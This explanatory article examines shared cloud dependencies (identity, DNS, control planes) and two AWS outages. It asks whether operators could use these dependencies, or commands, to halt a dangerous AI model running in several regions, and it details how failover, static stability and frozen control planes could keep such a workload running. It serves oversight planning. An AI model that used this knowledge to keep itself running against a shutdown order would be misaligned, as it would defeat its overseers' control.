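# Shared dependencies in multi-region clouds and whether they could be used to halt a workload

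## Regions, control planes and the services that regions share

A cloud provider rents out computing from data centers that it groups into regions, and it runs each region so that a failure there should leave the others working. But all regions share a few services, including sign-in, the domain name system (DNS) and the records of accounts and permissions. Providers either run these services from one place or copy them to every region at once. Outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2021 and October 2025 exposed these shared services as a weakness. The outages also raise the question of whether anyone who may need to halt a dangerous AI system could use a shared service to stop a workload in every region.

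Suppose a company serves a language model from two AWS regions, one in Oregon and one in Ireland. Each region has its own servers and its own copy of the model, and either can carry the whole load if the other fails. The company's engineers want to stop the model in both. They can delete the servers in each region in turn, provided that they can still sign in and the cloud still accepts their commands. Otherwise, they would have to look for something that both regions depend on. Whether losing it would stop the model depends on how the provider has divided the work between individual regions and shared services.

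### Regions, zones and partitions

The smallest unit in this division is the availability zone, which *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024) defines as one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. Zones in the same region are up to about 100 kilometers apart, far enough that a fire or flood should hit only one, but close enough to copy data between them within a few milliseconds. Every region has at least three zones. Servers and data exist only in one region unless the customer copies them to another. AWS lists 39 regions and 124 zones worldwide.

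When Amazon was planning its second region, in Ireland, it considered a different design. Customers would have had one global network, and the storage service S3 would have behaved as a single store that they could read and change from either side of the Atlantic. According to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS*, the company dropped the idea because errors could have spread between regions and caused large interruptions.

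Geo-redundancy means running a workload in more than one region so that it keeps running if any one of them fails. Google Cloud publishes the uptime it aims for at each level: 99.9% for a workload in one zone (about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month), 99.99% across several zones (4.3 minutes) and 99.999% across several regions (26 seconds). The reasoning behind such figures is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two copies are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, both are down together one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001). Google tells customers to expect no more than its 99.999% target, which is lower than the uptime this calculation gives.

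The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Let *p* be the share of time that each region's copy is down for reasons of its own, and *s* the share of time that a service both copies need is down. The workload is then down for 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*²) of the time, which for small values is close to *s* + *p*². With *p* at 0.1% and *s* at only 0.01%, the total is about 0.0101%, roughly a hundred times what two fully independent regions would give, and a third region would hardly change it. Engineers therefore want *s* to be as small as possible, and the shared service is also of interest to anyone looking for a way to halt the model in Oregon and Ireland at once. But the formula assumes that the workload goes down whenever the shared service does, and much of cloud engineering aims to keep workloads running when that happens.

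AWS groups its regions into partitions, which are more separate from each other than regions are. Each partition has its own identity system, and a login from one does not work in another. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* lists four: the standard commercial regions, China, the US government regions and the European Sovereign Cloud. Amazon launched the European one in January 2026, and Amazon's *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe* says it could run indefinitely even if it lost contact with the rest of the world. Oregon and Ireland are both in the commercial partition, so they share an identity system that a third copy of the model in the European Sovereign Cloud would not use.

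### Control plane and data plane

Providers split most services in two. The control plane creates, changes, lists and deletes resources. The data plane does the everyday work.

When the company adds a server in Ireland, the control plane of EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, finds a physical machine with room, assigns a network connection, prepares a disk, generates credentials, installs firewall rules and sends the configuration to the machine, according to AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones*. Once the server is running, the data plane has the simpler job of moving packets and reading and writing the disk. The physical machine keeps a local copy of all the routing information needed for this. If the control plane then fails, the server keeps running. It can even reboot without the control plane, according to AWS's *Static stability*.

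The control plane also deletes servers, so if it failed, the model would keep running and could not be shut down in the ordinary way. In this case, though, two control planes would have to fail, because EC2 has separate ones in Oregon and Ireland.

Users reach the model by a name, which a DNS record translates into a network address. Route 53, the AWS DNS service, has a single control plane for creating and editing these records. It is in Northern Virginia (us-east-1), a region that also hosts the control planes of several other services used by all commercial regions. The data plane, which answers lookups, runs in every region and in more than 200 smaller sites around the world. If the control plane fails, engineers can't remove the model's name or point it elsewhere, and users keep getting the last answer on record. Automatic health checks are also part of the data plane. If they are set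 up for failover and an attempt to halt the model stops it only in Oregon, Route 53 would send Oregon's users to Ireland without anyone using a control plane.

Control planes are statistically more likely to fail than data planes because they have more moving parts, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*. This more likely kind of failure leaves existing workloads running.

### Why regions share identity, DNS and metadata

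An identity service establishes who is making a request and whether they are allowed to make it. AWS requires every operation to pass through its identity service, IAM. The IAM control plane, in Northern Virginia, creates users and changes permissions, while a separate data plane in each region checks requests. Servers commonly use DNS to find their databases or storage by name. A metadata service stores facts about resources, such as which project owns a server, whether the account can pay and which policies apply. Google offers a check of this kind that services can run before they carry out an operation. Google Cloud's *Method: services.check* lists a lack of permission, disabled billing and a deleted project among the reasons for refusal.

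Unique names are one obstacle to giving each region its own complete set of these records, which would seem safer. S3 customers keep files in "buckets", and by default no two buckets in a partition can have the same name, even if they have different owners or are in different regions. If Oregon and Ireland each received a request for a bucket called "model-weights" in the same second, both would create it unless they coordinated with each other or through a third system. AWS prevents this by making every request to create or delete a bucket in the commercial partition depend on Northern Virginia.

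*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014) proves that separate copies of a database cannot guarantee uniqueness without coordination when users choose the values. They can guarantee it when any unused value will do, because each copy can include its own identifier in the values it assigns. AWS now offers bucket names of roughly this kind, which end in the customer's account number and the region's code, so in principle a region could check such a name without consulting the others.

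Permissions are another obstacle, because the order of changes matters. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Google's services. In one example, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may open a folder, then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. If the system loses track of which change came first, Bob may be able to read documents that Alice meant to keep from him. Google therefore gives each change a timestamp in a single worldwide order. Pang and colleagues explain that Google also cannot divide the records by geography, because a request to open any given file may come from anywhere. It copies all of them, more than two trillion access lists, to tens of data centers and answers most checks from a nearby copy.

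An authoritative record can be kept in one place or in many, and the choice affects how it fails. Microsoft sends every change to a given slice of its Entra identity directory through one primary copy, which passes the change to another data center before confirming it. A service that runs in only one place is vulnerable to failures there, while copies in every region let it survive the loss of one but can all receive the same bad change. Google Cloud warns customers that a mistake in the settings of one global load balancer, which spreads requests among servers, can make an application unavailable on every continent.

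### When a dependency fails

AWS uses the term static stability for a design in which a system keeps working unchanged while something it depends on is down. The running server is one example. Customers can build this into their own systems by paying for spare capacity in advance. A workload that needs six servers could run nine, or 50% more, with three in each of three zones. If a zone fails, six are left and nobody has to launch anything.

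A model service built this way is also harder to halt by taking away something it depends on. A statically stable system continues with the last information it received, and AWS mentions deletions among the updates that such a system may miss. If an order to withdraw a permission is given just before contact fails, it might not arrive until contact returns.

Some requests do need a fresh check, and the designer must decide what happens when the check is impossible. A system that fails open lets the request through, while one that fails closed refuses it. Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* recommends failing open when a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a customer may send per minute, is unavailable. Google regularly injects a small number of errors into the limiter so that no service comes to rely on it. Permission checks usually need to fail closed. Pang and colleagues set a high availability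 target for Zanzibar because, without an explicit authorization, the services using it would have to turn their users away.

Many systems fall between the two. Google asks services that use its metadata check to reuse each result for 60 seconds where they can, and for much longer if the checker returns errors. An outage of the checker therefore has little effect at first on customers whose requests passed recently, but it may immediately affect a customer with no stored result.

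### Four effects and two routes

"The cloud went down" can describe several different conditions, and most of them would not satisfy the engineers who want their model to stop.

| Effect | Meaning | Example with the two-region model |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Nobody can start or change anything | The server control planes fail in both regions; the company can neither add nor delete servers, and the existing ones go on answering users |
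| Lockout | People cannot sign in | The company's sign-in provider fails; the engineers lose access while the model keeps running |
| Disconnection | Users cannot reach the workload | The model's name no longer leads to an address; its servers continue with a long calculation |
| Stop | Computation ends | The servers in both regions shut down |

Disconnection might be enough if the danger lay in what the model told its users, but it would do little about a model partway through a task that needed no users. A lockout could make matters worse by keeping out the people who would otherwise give the order to stop. Careful customers prepare for lockouts. AWS's *Appendix A* recommends creating an emergency administrator account in advance and keeping its password in a vault, because creating the account during a failure would require the IAM control plane.

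There are two ways to cause any of these effects. A halt by outage takes away a shared service that the workload needs. For example, if someone disables the identity service, the model's servers stop working once they can no longer renew the credentials they use to read their storage. A halt by command uses a shared service that is still working. For example, an administrator withdraws the servers' permissions, or the provider marks the whole project as deleted, and later requests are refused. Commands also take time to work. Google warns of a general delay of 60 seconds before a policy change takes effect in its metadata check.

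The routes can interfere with each other, because an outage of the control plane also prevents commands from being issued. A well-built workload is also better protected against such an outage than against a command. Google Cloud's *Architecting disaster recovery for cloud infrastructure outages* advises customers that their critical operations should not depend on creating a server or updating a permission. A company that follows this advice is at little risk from an outage of the services that do those things, but the same precautions do not protect it against a valid command to delete its servers.

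## What providers' documents say is central

AWS publishes a list of the services that have a single control plane for all its commercial regions, with the region that hosts each one. Most of these control planes are in Northern Virginia, and three are in Oregon. The company that serves its model from Oregon and Ireland has no servers in Northern Virginia, but it cannot change its users, permissions or DNS records if the control planes there fail.

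### The services that AWS controls from one region

AWS covers identity, accounts and private DNS in one appendix to its guide on fault isolation. *Appendix B* covers the services that run at the edge of AWS's network, in small sites near users. *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*, a guide on the community site AWS re:Post, gives some locations that the appendices leave out.

| Service | Control plane | Freezes if the control plane fails | Continues |
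|---|---|---|---|
| IAM (identity and permissions) | Northern Virginia | Creating users, changing permissions and passwords | Checking requests from existing users and servers |
| Organizations (groups of accounts) | Northern Virginia | Opening and closing accounts, changing company-wide policies | Enforcing existing policies |
| Account Management | Northern Virginia | Opening or closing an account in the web console, updating contact details | Existing accounts |
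| Route 53 (public and private DNS) | Northern Virginia | Editing records | Answering lookups, health checks, automatic failover |
| CloudFront (delivery of cached content) | Northern Virginia | Changing settings, withdrawing cached content | Serving content, switching to a backup source |
| Certificates and web firewall for CloudFront | Northern Virginia | Adding certificates, changing firewall rules | Existing certificates and their renewal, existing rules |
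| Shield Advanced (defense against floods of traffic) | Northern Virginia | Protecting more resources | Existing protection |
| Global Accelerator (routing from fixed addresses to servers) | Oregon | Changing each region's share of traffic | Existing routes, automatic failover |
| Application Recovery Controller (switches for moving traffic) | Oregon | Setting up switches | Operating the switches |
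| Network Manager (settings for wide-area networks) | Oregon | Changing networks through it | The networks themselves |

Every failure in the table causes a freeze, which can hinder an attempt to halt a workload. For example, if the company served its model through CloudFront and then shut the model down, it could not withdraw answers that CloudFront had already cached during the freeze.

AWS Organizations lets a company manage many AWS accounts together and set policies that limit what anyone in them may do, such as which regions they may use. It has no data plane of its own. IAM applies the policies when it checks each request, so they stay in force if Organizations fails, but nobody can add or lift a restriction until it recovers. Closing an account through Organizations also requires its control plane, which is in Northern Virginia. A plan to halt the workload by adding a restriction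 or closing its account would therefore need that region to be working.

One of these dependencies crosses the boundary between partitions. AWS requires every account in its US government partition to have a matching account in the commercial partition. Opening a government account relies on the Northern Virginia region, but opening an account in the China partition does not.

Application Recovery Controller lets customers make one kind of change, redirecting traffic, while its control plane is down. Customers set up switches in advance, and a cluster with addresses in five regions stores each switch's position. When an engineer flips a switch, Route 53's health checks read the new position and DNS answers change. AWS tells customers to write down the five addresses beforehand, because looking them up requires the control plane in Oregon. It also tells them to flip the switches from the command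 line, since the web console might be unavailable. With this preparation, the company could move its users from Oregon to Ireland while the control planes in Northern Virginia and Oregon were down.

### Dependencies that are easy to miss

Like creating and deleting S3 buckets, changing some bucket settings depends on Northern Virginia. AWS re:Post lists 15 kinds of these settings, including encryption, version history, copying to another region and the policy that controls who may open the bucket. Suppose the engineers try to stop the model in Ireland by changing that policy, so that the servers there can no longer read the bucket that holds the model's files. They send the request to Ireland, but it may fail if Northern Virginia is down, and the servers can meanwhile go on reading and writing files in the bucket.

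Sign-in has a similar dependency. Many companies use IAM Identity Center, which gives employees one login for all their company's AWS accounts. A company can place it in Oregon, but by default it sends people through a global sign-in address in Northern Virginia. An outage there could lock out engineers even if their servers and Identity Center are in Oregon. AWS re:Post recommends changing the default to a regional address and accepting logins through several regions.

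Users who sign in to the web console directly, without Identity Center, can also try a regional address. AWS says only that this "might" work when a region loses contact with the others, and that users might be unable to confirm their identity with a certain type of hardware key.

The last group consists of services that need a new DNS record whenever a customer creates a resource. When the company adds a load balancer in Ireland, AWS gives it a name, and only the Route 53 control plane in Northern Virginia can add that name to the DNS. AWS re:Post lists the same dependency for managed databases, private network connections, web addresses for small programs that run on demand, and managed Kubernetes, which is software for running applications across many servers.

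Ordinary servers are not on that list. If Northern Virginia fails, the company can still add or delete them through the EC2 control planes in Oregon and Ireland, though it may be unable to put a new load balancer in front of them. According to the documents, the engineers could therefore still stop the model by deleting its servers in each region, if they already had working credentials.

### How a permission change reaches every region

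Suppose the engineers instead withdraw the permission that lets the model's servers read their storage. They send the request to the IAM control plane, which records the change and copies it to the data plane in each enabled region. AWS describes these data planes as essentially read-only replicas, which use the rules to check requests but cannot change them. Each runs in at least three zones and has enough capacity to keep working if one fails. Because copying takes time, the data plane in Oregon may briefly refuse a request that the one in Ireland would still allow.

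Oregon and Ireland each use their own copy of the rules to decide on requests, without having to contact Northern Virginia. If the control plane fails before the engineers submit their change, the permission stays in force in both regions. If the control plane accepts the change but a network fault has cut off Ireland, Oregon starts refusing the servers' requests while Ireland keeps allowing them.

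A region with an old copy of the rules does not fail open, because it still refuses whatever those rules forbid. It also still has to establish who is making the request. Many workloads prove their identity with temporary credentials from AWS's Security Token Service, which has only a data plane. AWS says a region that has lost contact with the others can keep issuing these credentials for at least 24 hours.

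An outage of the identity control plane would therefore leave the model running with its permissions frozen. To make authorization fail in both Oregon and Ireland, someone would have to disable two separate data planes or send a harmful change through the control plane while it was working.

A company can also change a person's permissions without using the control plane. AWS suggests writing a policy in advance that gives administrator rights to anyone whose login session carries a particular tag. In an emergency, the company's own sign-in system adds the tag when an engineer logs in, and the region applies the existing policy. The same method could give selected engineers the right to delete the model's servers, even if nobody could edit permissions.

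### What static stability costs

AWS generally advises setting up in advance everything that a recovery would need. In its example, a workload that needs six servers runs nine, which is 50% extra, but the percentage depends on the number of zones. To survive the loss of one zone, a workload that needs *n* servers and runs in *z* zones must have *n*/(*z* − 1) servers in each. The extra capacity is 1/(*z* − 1) of what the workload needs, or 50% with three zones and 33% with four. The same formula applies to regions, so the company with a full copy of its model in both Oregon and Ireland pays for 100% more capacity than it needs. AWS re:Post notes that some preparations, such as creating a bucket or an emergency user early, need not cost anything extra.

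The cheaper approach is to run only six servers, two in each of three zones, and launch more after a failure. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* warns that this works less well in a large failure, because it needs both a working control plane and enough free machines in the surviving zones. If this workload lost a zone and the regional EC2 control plane at the same time, it would still run on four servers, though some users might get slow responses or none.

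### Azure's nonregional services

Microsoft uses the word "nonregional" for services that customers do not place in a particular region. Microsoft's *Azure nonregional services* divides them into global services, which run in many regions worldwide, and geographic services, which run in one or more regions within a larger area. The global and geographic services together include:

- Azure DNS, Traffic Manager and Front Door, which direct users to servers
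- Azure Policy, subscriptions and management groups, which organize accounts and the rules for them
- the Azure portal, where administrators work
- Entra ID, the identity service, which can be global or geographic depending on a choice the customer makes when setting it up.

This list is from the documentation for Microsoft's cloud in China. For the main cloud, Microsoft's *What are Azure regions?* gives Azure DNS as an example of a nonregional service, and *Azure services that support multiple regions* lists Front Door. If one region fails, a copy of a global service in another region can take over, so Microsoft tells customers they don't need to plan for regional failures of these services.

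Azure Resource Manager is not on the list, although it handles every request to Azure's control plane. According to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, all these requests go to one web address for the worldwide cloud, and the US government and China clouds have their own. Stored data remains available even if the worldwide address does not respond.

Resource Manager has a single address but runs a separate copy in each region. Customers can still create a central dependency when they put servers, databases and other resources into groups, because each group has a home region that stores its records. Microsoft's *What is Azure Resource Manager?* warns that if the home region is down, customers may be unable to change the group's resources in other regions, though those resources would keep running. Customers may also be unable to change global resources such as Azure DNS and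 Front Door.

Suppose the company ran its model on Azure and put the servers from both regions into one group. When Resource Manager is working, deleting a group deletes everything in it, so the engineers could remove the servers in both regions with one command. But an outage in the group's home region might prevent them from shutting down the servers in either region. Microsoft advises customers to keep resources in the same region as their group. That would reduce the risk from an outage, but the engineers would have to delete a separate group for each region.

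### Google's global resources

Google Cloud lists 11 regions in the Americas, Europe and Asia where its global internal services can run, rather than assigning them to one home region. It says that it updates these services one region at a time to catch problems early. All Google Cloud services depend on a data plane for identity and on internal services for logging, metadata and workflow management. To send commands to Google's services, customers also need DNS, global load balancers and Google's network sites to be working. Google keeps permissions, global firewall rules and load balancer settings in databases that it copies between regions.

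When an administrator changes a permission, Google stores the change in several regions before it reports success, then copies it to the others. Every region has its own copy for checking requests, as at AWS. Unlike AWS, Google Cloud designs the control plane to survive the loss of any one region, so no single region's failure should prevent permission changes everywhere. Cloud DNS accepts each change in one region before copying it, and if that region fails, the most recent changes may be unavailable elsewhere.

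Google Cloud also classifies the resources that customers create. Servers and AI chips belong to a single zone, while networks, firewall rules, routes and the disk images used to start servers are global. If the company ran both copies of its model on the same Google network, one firewall rule could disconnect them from their users, though the servers would continue any calculation already in progress. This would be a halt by command, and adding the rule would require a working control plane. Google offers regional, read-only views of some global settings so that customers' software can avoid faults in the global control plane, but nobody can add a rule through them.

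### How far to trust the documents

These documents describe how the providers intend their systems to behave, but a fault can make a system behave differently. For example, AWS writes that access to existing resources does not depend on the control plane and is unaffected by "any control plane impairment". An outage of Microsoft's Resource Manager has affected several regions, although Microsoft describes the service as having a separate copy in each region. *Deep Dive* (Burns and Pannell, 2022) reports that the outage lasted 35 hours and affected 3% of requests worldwide. Its main effects were in at least six regions across North America, Europe and Asia, and it disrupted other internal Microsoft services that relied on Resource Manager.

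A provider also cannot list a dependency it has not noticed. Google Cloud helps some customers look for "unexpected service dependencies" before busy dates such as Black Friday, which implies that the published list is not enough. Google warns that the lower-level details may change, and asks customers who want to know more to contact its sales staff.

The documents can also be out of date. AWS first published its guide to fault isolation in November 2022, and the later AWS re:Post article quotes it at length. The article says that Identity Center must be in a single region, but Okta, which sells sign-in services, reports that AWS now supports several regions for customers who use an outside sign-in provider. The article also says that requests for temporary credentials go to Northern Virginia by default, but AWS now handles requests to the global address in the region where they originate,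 except in regions that customers have to switch on themselves. *Appendix B* omits the failover option that AWS introduced for DNS changes in November 2025. In all three cases, the older text makes Northern Virginia look more central than it now is. Any dependencies that AWS has not noticed would have the opposite effect.

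## The AWS outages of December 2021 and October 2025

According to AWS's documents, a failure of the control planes in Northern Virginia should prevent customers from making changes but leave their existing workloads running. Two long outages in the region tested this, one on December 7, 2021 and the other on October 19 and 20, 2025. AWS published a summary of each, with times in Pacific time. In both outages, servers that were already running stayed up, though some applications on them lost other services they needed.

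### December 7, 2021: a congested link

AWS runs its customers' applications and most of its own services on a main network. A separate internal network holds services that the others depend on, including monitoring, internal DNS, authorization and parts of the EC2 control plane. AWS (2021) traces the December 2021 outage to the devices that connect the two networks.

At 7:30 AM, an automated system began to change the capacity of a service on the main network. This caused many programs on the internal network to behave unexpectedly and open so many connections that they overwhelmed the devices between the two networks. Requests slowed down or failed, and the programs retried them, which added to the load. The programs should have waited longer after each failure, but a bug prevented this. AWS had used the code for many years without triggering the bug.

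The congestion also left AWS's engineers without live monitoring data, so they turned to logs. They noticed errors in internal DNS and moved the DNS traffic to less crowded paths, finishing at 9:28 AM. This ended the DNS errors but not the congestion. The engineers then worked to isolate the heaviest sources of traffic, turn off some services and add network capacity. Progress was slow, partly because the deployment tools ran on the same internal network and partly because the engineers were taking care not to break the many customer applications that still worked. The devices fully recovered at 2:22 PM, almost seven hours after the trouble began.

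Most of the effects were freezes, in which customers had trouble making changes but existing resources kept working. From 7:33 AM, customers had trouble launching servers and listing the ones they had, and launches did not recover until 2:40 PM. Existing load balancers stayed healthy, but adding servers to them took longer than usual. The Route 53 control plane was impaired from 7:30 AM to 2:30 PM, so customers could not change their DNS records, but Route 53 kept answering lookups from the existing ones.

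Every commercial region shares that control plane, so the company that runs its model in Oregon and Ireland could not have removed the model's name from DNS until the afternoon.

People also could not reliably sign in to the web console in Northern Virginia until 2:22 PM. The Security Token Service was slow for people who log in through some outside identity providers, and it did not fully recover until 4:28 PM.

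The disconnection affected some routes into AWS services more than the services themselves. S3 and the database service DynamoDB worked, but customers had trouble reaching them through private network connections. Lambda, which runs small programs on demand, also worked normally. But many customers call those programs through API Gateway, which was returning errors, so users could be unable to reach a program that was still working.

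AWS writes that running servers "were unaffected by this event". However, a freeze can turn into a stop if it lasts long enough. Existing containers (packaged programs that run on servers) continued normally, but customers could not restart any that crashed because EC2 could not supply the capacity. AWS eventually had to replace many API Gateway servers, and the automatic replacement also had to wait for EC2. AWS does not report how many containers customers lost this way, so the outage does not show how quickly a frozen workload shrinks.

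### October 19 and 20, 2025: an empty DNS record

The second outage began with DynamoDB, which many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB in each region through a DNS name that points to a large and changing set of load balancers. The service has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS updates them automatically.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of this system. A planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each DNS name and how much traffic each should get. Three updaters, which AWS calls DNS Enactors, then copy the plan into Route 53. Each runs in a separate zone so that updates can continue if a zone fails. An updater checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied, and then updates the names in turn.

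Late on October 19, two of the updaters interfered with each other:

1. The first updater checked its plan and started work, but unusually long delays forced it to retry several names.
2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. The second updater took one of the newest and quickly applied it to every name.
3. Having finished, the second updater started a routine clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
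4. At the same time, the first updater reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check should have prevented this, but the check was out of date by then.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. This removed every address from the record.
6. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so none of the updaters could apply another plan. People had to repair the record by hand.

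AWS had put the updaters in separate zones to make them independent, but all three edited the same records. This made the records a shared dependency, and one bad edit removed the name across the whole region.

Route 53 does not seem to have malfunctioned. It accepted a change from a program that had permission to make it, then answered DNS queries accordingly. In that respect the outage began more like a halt by command than a halt by outage, although nobody intended the command. From 11:48 PM, all attempts to open new connections to DynamoDB in Northern Virginia through its public name failed.

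Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 AM. By 1:15 AM, temporary fixes had let some of AWS's internal services reconnect, and by 2:25 AM they had restored all the DNS information. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their cached DNS answers expired. DynamoDB had been unreachable for almost three hours.

Each region has its own DNS plan, so DynamoDB's addresses in Oregon and Ireland stayed in place. The separation between regions worked as intended here, even though AWS used the same kind of automation in other regions, which it turned off worldwide after the outage.

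### Expired leases and an overloaded recovery

The outage continued after AWS repaired DynamoDB, because EC2 depends on DynamoDB to keep track of physical machines. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each machine, a registration that expires unless the program renews it by checking the machine's state every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 PM, and leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. Customers' servers on those machines kept running, but EC2 would not put new ones there. Customers who asked for a server got an error about insufficient capacity, even though the machines were still present.

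When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the managers tried to renew a very large number of leases at once. The attempts took so long that they expired before they were complete, and each expired attempt led to another, a condition engineers call congestive collapse. Suppose a manager can process *r* attempts per second and each attempt expires after *t* seconds. At most *r* × *t* of the attempts waiting in a queue can then succeed. With made-up values of 10 attempts per second and a limit of 300 seconds, at most 3,000 can succeed. If 10,000 machines need leases at the same moment, the other 7,000 attempts expire in the queue. Their retries join the queue while the manager may still be spending time on attempts that can no longer succeed.

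AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several things, the engineers limited incoming requests at 4:14 AM and began restarting selected managers, which emptied the queues. Every machine in the region had a lease again by 5:28 AM.

The system that sends network settings to servers had also built up a backlog. From 6:21 AM, the system fell behind, and new servers started without the network connections they needed. The delays ended by 10:36 AM. Engineers began to relax the limits on requests at 11:23 AM, and EC2 fully recovered at 1:50 PM, more than 11 hours after DynamoDB's DNS records were restored.

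The late network settings also disrupted AWS's Network Load Balancers. A separate system regularly checks whether each part of a load balancer is healthy, and it had begun to use new servers whose settings had not fully arrived. Some checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, so the system kept removing healthy parts from DNS and putting them back. This extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays set off automatic failovers that took capacity in whole zones out of use. At 9:36 AM engineers turned off automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back.

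The effects again fall into four groups.

| Effect | What happened in Northern Virginia | When |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Customers could not reliably launch servers | 11:48 PM to 1:50 PM |
| Freeze | Customers could not reliably launch containers | 11:45 PM to 2:20 PM |
| Lockout | Console sign-in failed for many users | 11:51 PM to 1:25 AM |
| Lockout | The Security Token Service returned errors or was slow | 11:51 PM to 1:19 AM, then 8:31 to 9:59 AM |
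| Disconnection | Systems could not open new connections to DynamoDB | 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM |
| Disconnection | Some load balancers failed to connect users to servers | 5:30 AM to 2:09 PM |
| Stop | Automatic systems shut down some of the servers behind Lambda | From 7:04 AM |

AWS writes that servers launched before the outage "remained healthy and did not experience any impact". The servers behind Lambda were a partial exception. Failed load balancer checks triggered their termination more than four hours after DynamoDB had recovered, so a lack of DynamoDB did not stop them. AWS could not launch enough replacements and had to hold back some of Lambda's less urgent work. Capacity did not recover until 11:27 AM. Customers who used load balancer checks to decide when to replace a server could in principle have lost servers in the same way, but AWS mentions only its own.

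This was the closest either outage came to ending computation directly, and it happened because a working system acted on wrong information. Some Redshift data clusters also became unavailable, though more slowly, after their machines' credentials expired.

### Ordering a server to stop during the outage

Suppose the company had also run a copy of its model in Northern Virginia, and its engineers decided at 2:00 AM on October 20 to stop it. They would normally ask the EC2 control plane to stop or delete the servers. But by then the leases on some physical machines had run out, and AWS explains that such a machine needed a new lease before any server on it could change state. Stopping a server is a change of state, so the order would probably have failed or had to wait while the model kept running.

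The wait to stop a server could have lasted until 5:28 AM, when the last machines got their leases back. EC2 continued to limit requests after that, and AWS does not say whether the limits applied to requests to stop servers. It also does not say how many customers tried to stop a server or how many failed. Some deletions must have gone through, because AWS mentions servers "terminated during the event" whose network settings it updated afterwards. An engineer who tried to stop a server in the first few minutes, before the machine's lease ran out, might have succeeded.

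Engineers who could log in to the server could also tell its operating system to shut down. The lease exists partly so that EC2 records such a shutdown correctly. Without a lease, the operating system could presumably still end the computation, but EC2 might have continued to list the server as running. The engineers would have needed another way to confirm that the model had stopped.

The December 2021 outage might have obstructed them in a different way. AWS mentions errors in launching and listing servers but does not discuss stopping them. An engineer has to identify a server before deleting it, so a listing failure could delay the order unless the company kept its own inventory.

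Both outages therefore suggest that anyone planning to halt a workload by deleting its servers and disabling services it depends on should send the delete commands first.

AWS reports no expired leases in Oregon or Ireland, where EC2 has its own control planes. The engineers could have deleted the servers there at any time that night if they could sign in.

### What crossed regional borders

Sign-in was one of the functions that failed beyond Northern Virginia. AWS identifies four effects on customers in other regions:

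- From 11:51 PM to 1:25 AM, some people got errors when they tried to sign in to the web console in other regions. They were using either an account's root login, which has full control of the account, or a company sign-in system set up to go through AWS's global sign-in address.
- From 11:47 PM to 1:20 AM, customers in every region were unable to run queries in Redshift, a service for analyzing large amounts of data, if they used IAM user credentials.
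- From 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM, customers could not create, view or update support cases.
- Until 2:32 AM, changes to DynamoDB tables that customers copy between regions were late in travelling to and from Northern Virginia. Customers could still use the copies in other regions.

The first of these could have delayed the engineers in Oregon and Ireland by up to 94 minutes. It would have affected them less if they had already signed in or had credentials that worked from the command line, because each region checks requests against its own copy of the rules.

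Two other sign-in failures may have affected more regions than AWS makes clear. Ordinary IAM users also had trouble with the console, but AWS does not specify in which regions. Customers who had set up IAM Identity Center in Northern Virginia could not sign in through it, presumably even if their servers were elsewhere. AWS had warned of the same problem in an earlier incident, when it told Identity Center customers in Northern Virginia that they might get errors when logging in to other regions' consoles. IsDown, a service that tracks providers' status pages, preserves that notice.

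The Redshift failure is a clear example of a hidden dependency. Every region has its own copy of the identity rules, but Redshift used an IAM interface in Northern Virginia to look up a user's groups, which AWS calls a defect. Of the four effects, this one came closest to interrupting everyday work in every region at once. An application in Ireland that read its data from Redshift with IAM credentials would have lost access to that data for an hour and a half, although the data and the machines holding it were in Ireland. Redshift itself kept running, and customers who connected with users defined inside it had no trouble.

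The support system failed in a more unusual way. It moved to another region as AWS had planned, but it still relied on a subsystem that holds customer account data. AWS had designed the support system to let customers in if that subsystem did not respond successfully. Instead, the subsystem returned invalid responses, which caused the support system to turn legitimate customers away.

That difference is relevant to a deliberate halt because a precaution against missing responses may give no protection when a shared service is working and denies a request. The failure also closed one of the channels that a locked-out customer might use to ask AWS to shut something down. That channel was also disrupted in December 2021, when AWS had trouble accepting support cases from 7:33 AM to 2:25 PM because its support center relied on the internal network.

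The list of four may be incomplete. AWS's explanation of the Redshift failure mentions an "impairment" of IAM but does not say whether customers elsewhere could still change permissions. UNC ITS's *Major AWS Outage (US-East)* (2025), a status page of the University of North Carolina's IT department, relayed a broader statement during the outage, in which AWS confirmed the recovery of "global services and features that rely on US-EAST-1". The page does not name them.

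### Why people called it a worldwide outage

Some reports gave the impression of a much wider failure, as in the News Radio 1470 headline *Latest On Worldwide Outages To Amazon's AWS Cloud Network* (2025). *AWS outage resolved, Duke services restored*, from Duke University's IT office, described connectivity problems for websites and applications around the world but placed the origin in the US-East region.

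Both descriptions are compatible with AWS's account if "worldwide" refers to the users. A website that runs only in Northern Virginia can have visitors in every country, and all of them lose access when that region has an outage. The University of North Carolina said it had difficulties because many of its systems, and those of its suppliers, were in the affected region. Its page lists the teaching platform Canvas and the video service Zoom among the affected services.

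Customers who could move to another region could avoid the outage. At 7:55 AM on October 20, about eight hours into it, the software company Gurobi advised its customers to switch temporarily to a different AWS region (*AWS Operational Issue US-EAST-1 (N. Virginia)*, 2025). This is only one company's judgment, but it fits AWS's description of a regional failure with a few effects elsewhere. A model with complete copies in Oregon and Ireland would probably have stayed available to its users through the night, unless it depended on Northern Virginia in some way its owners had overlooked.

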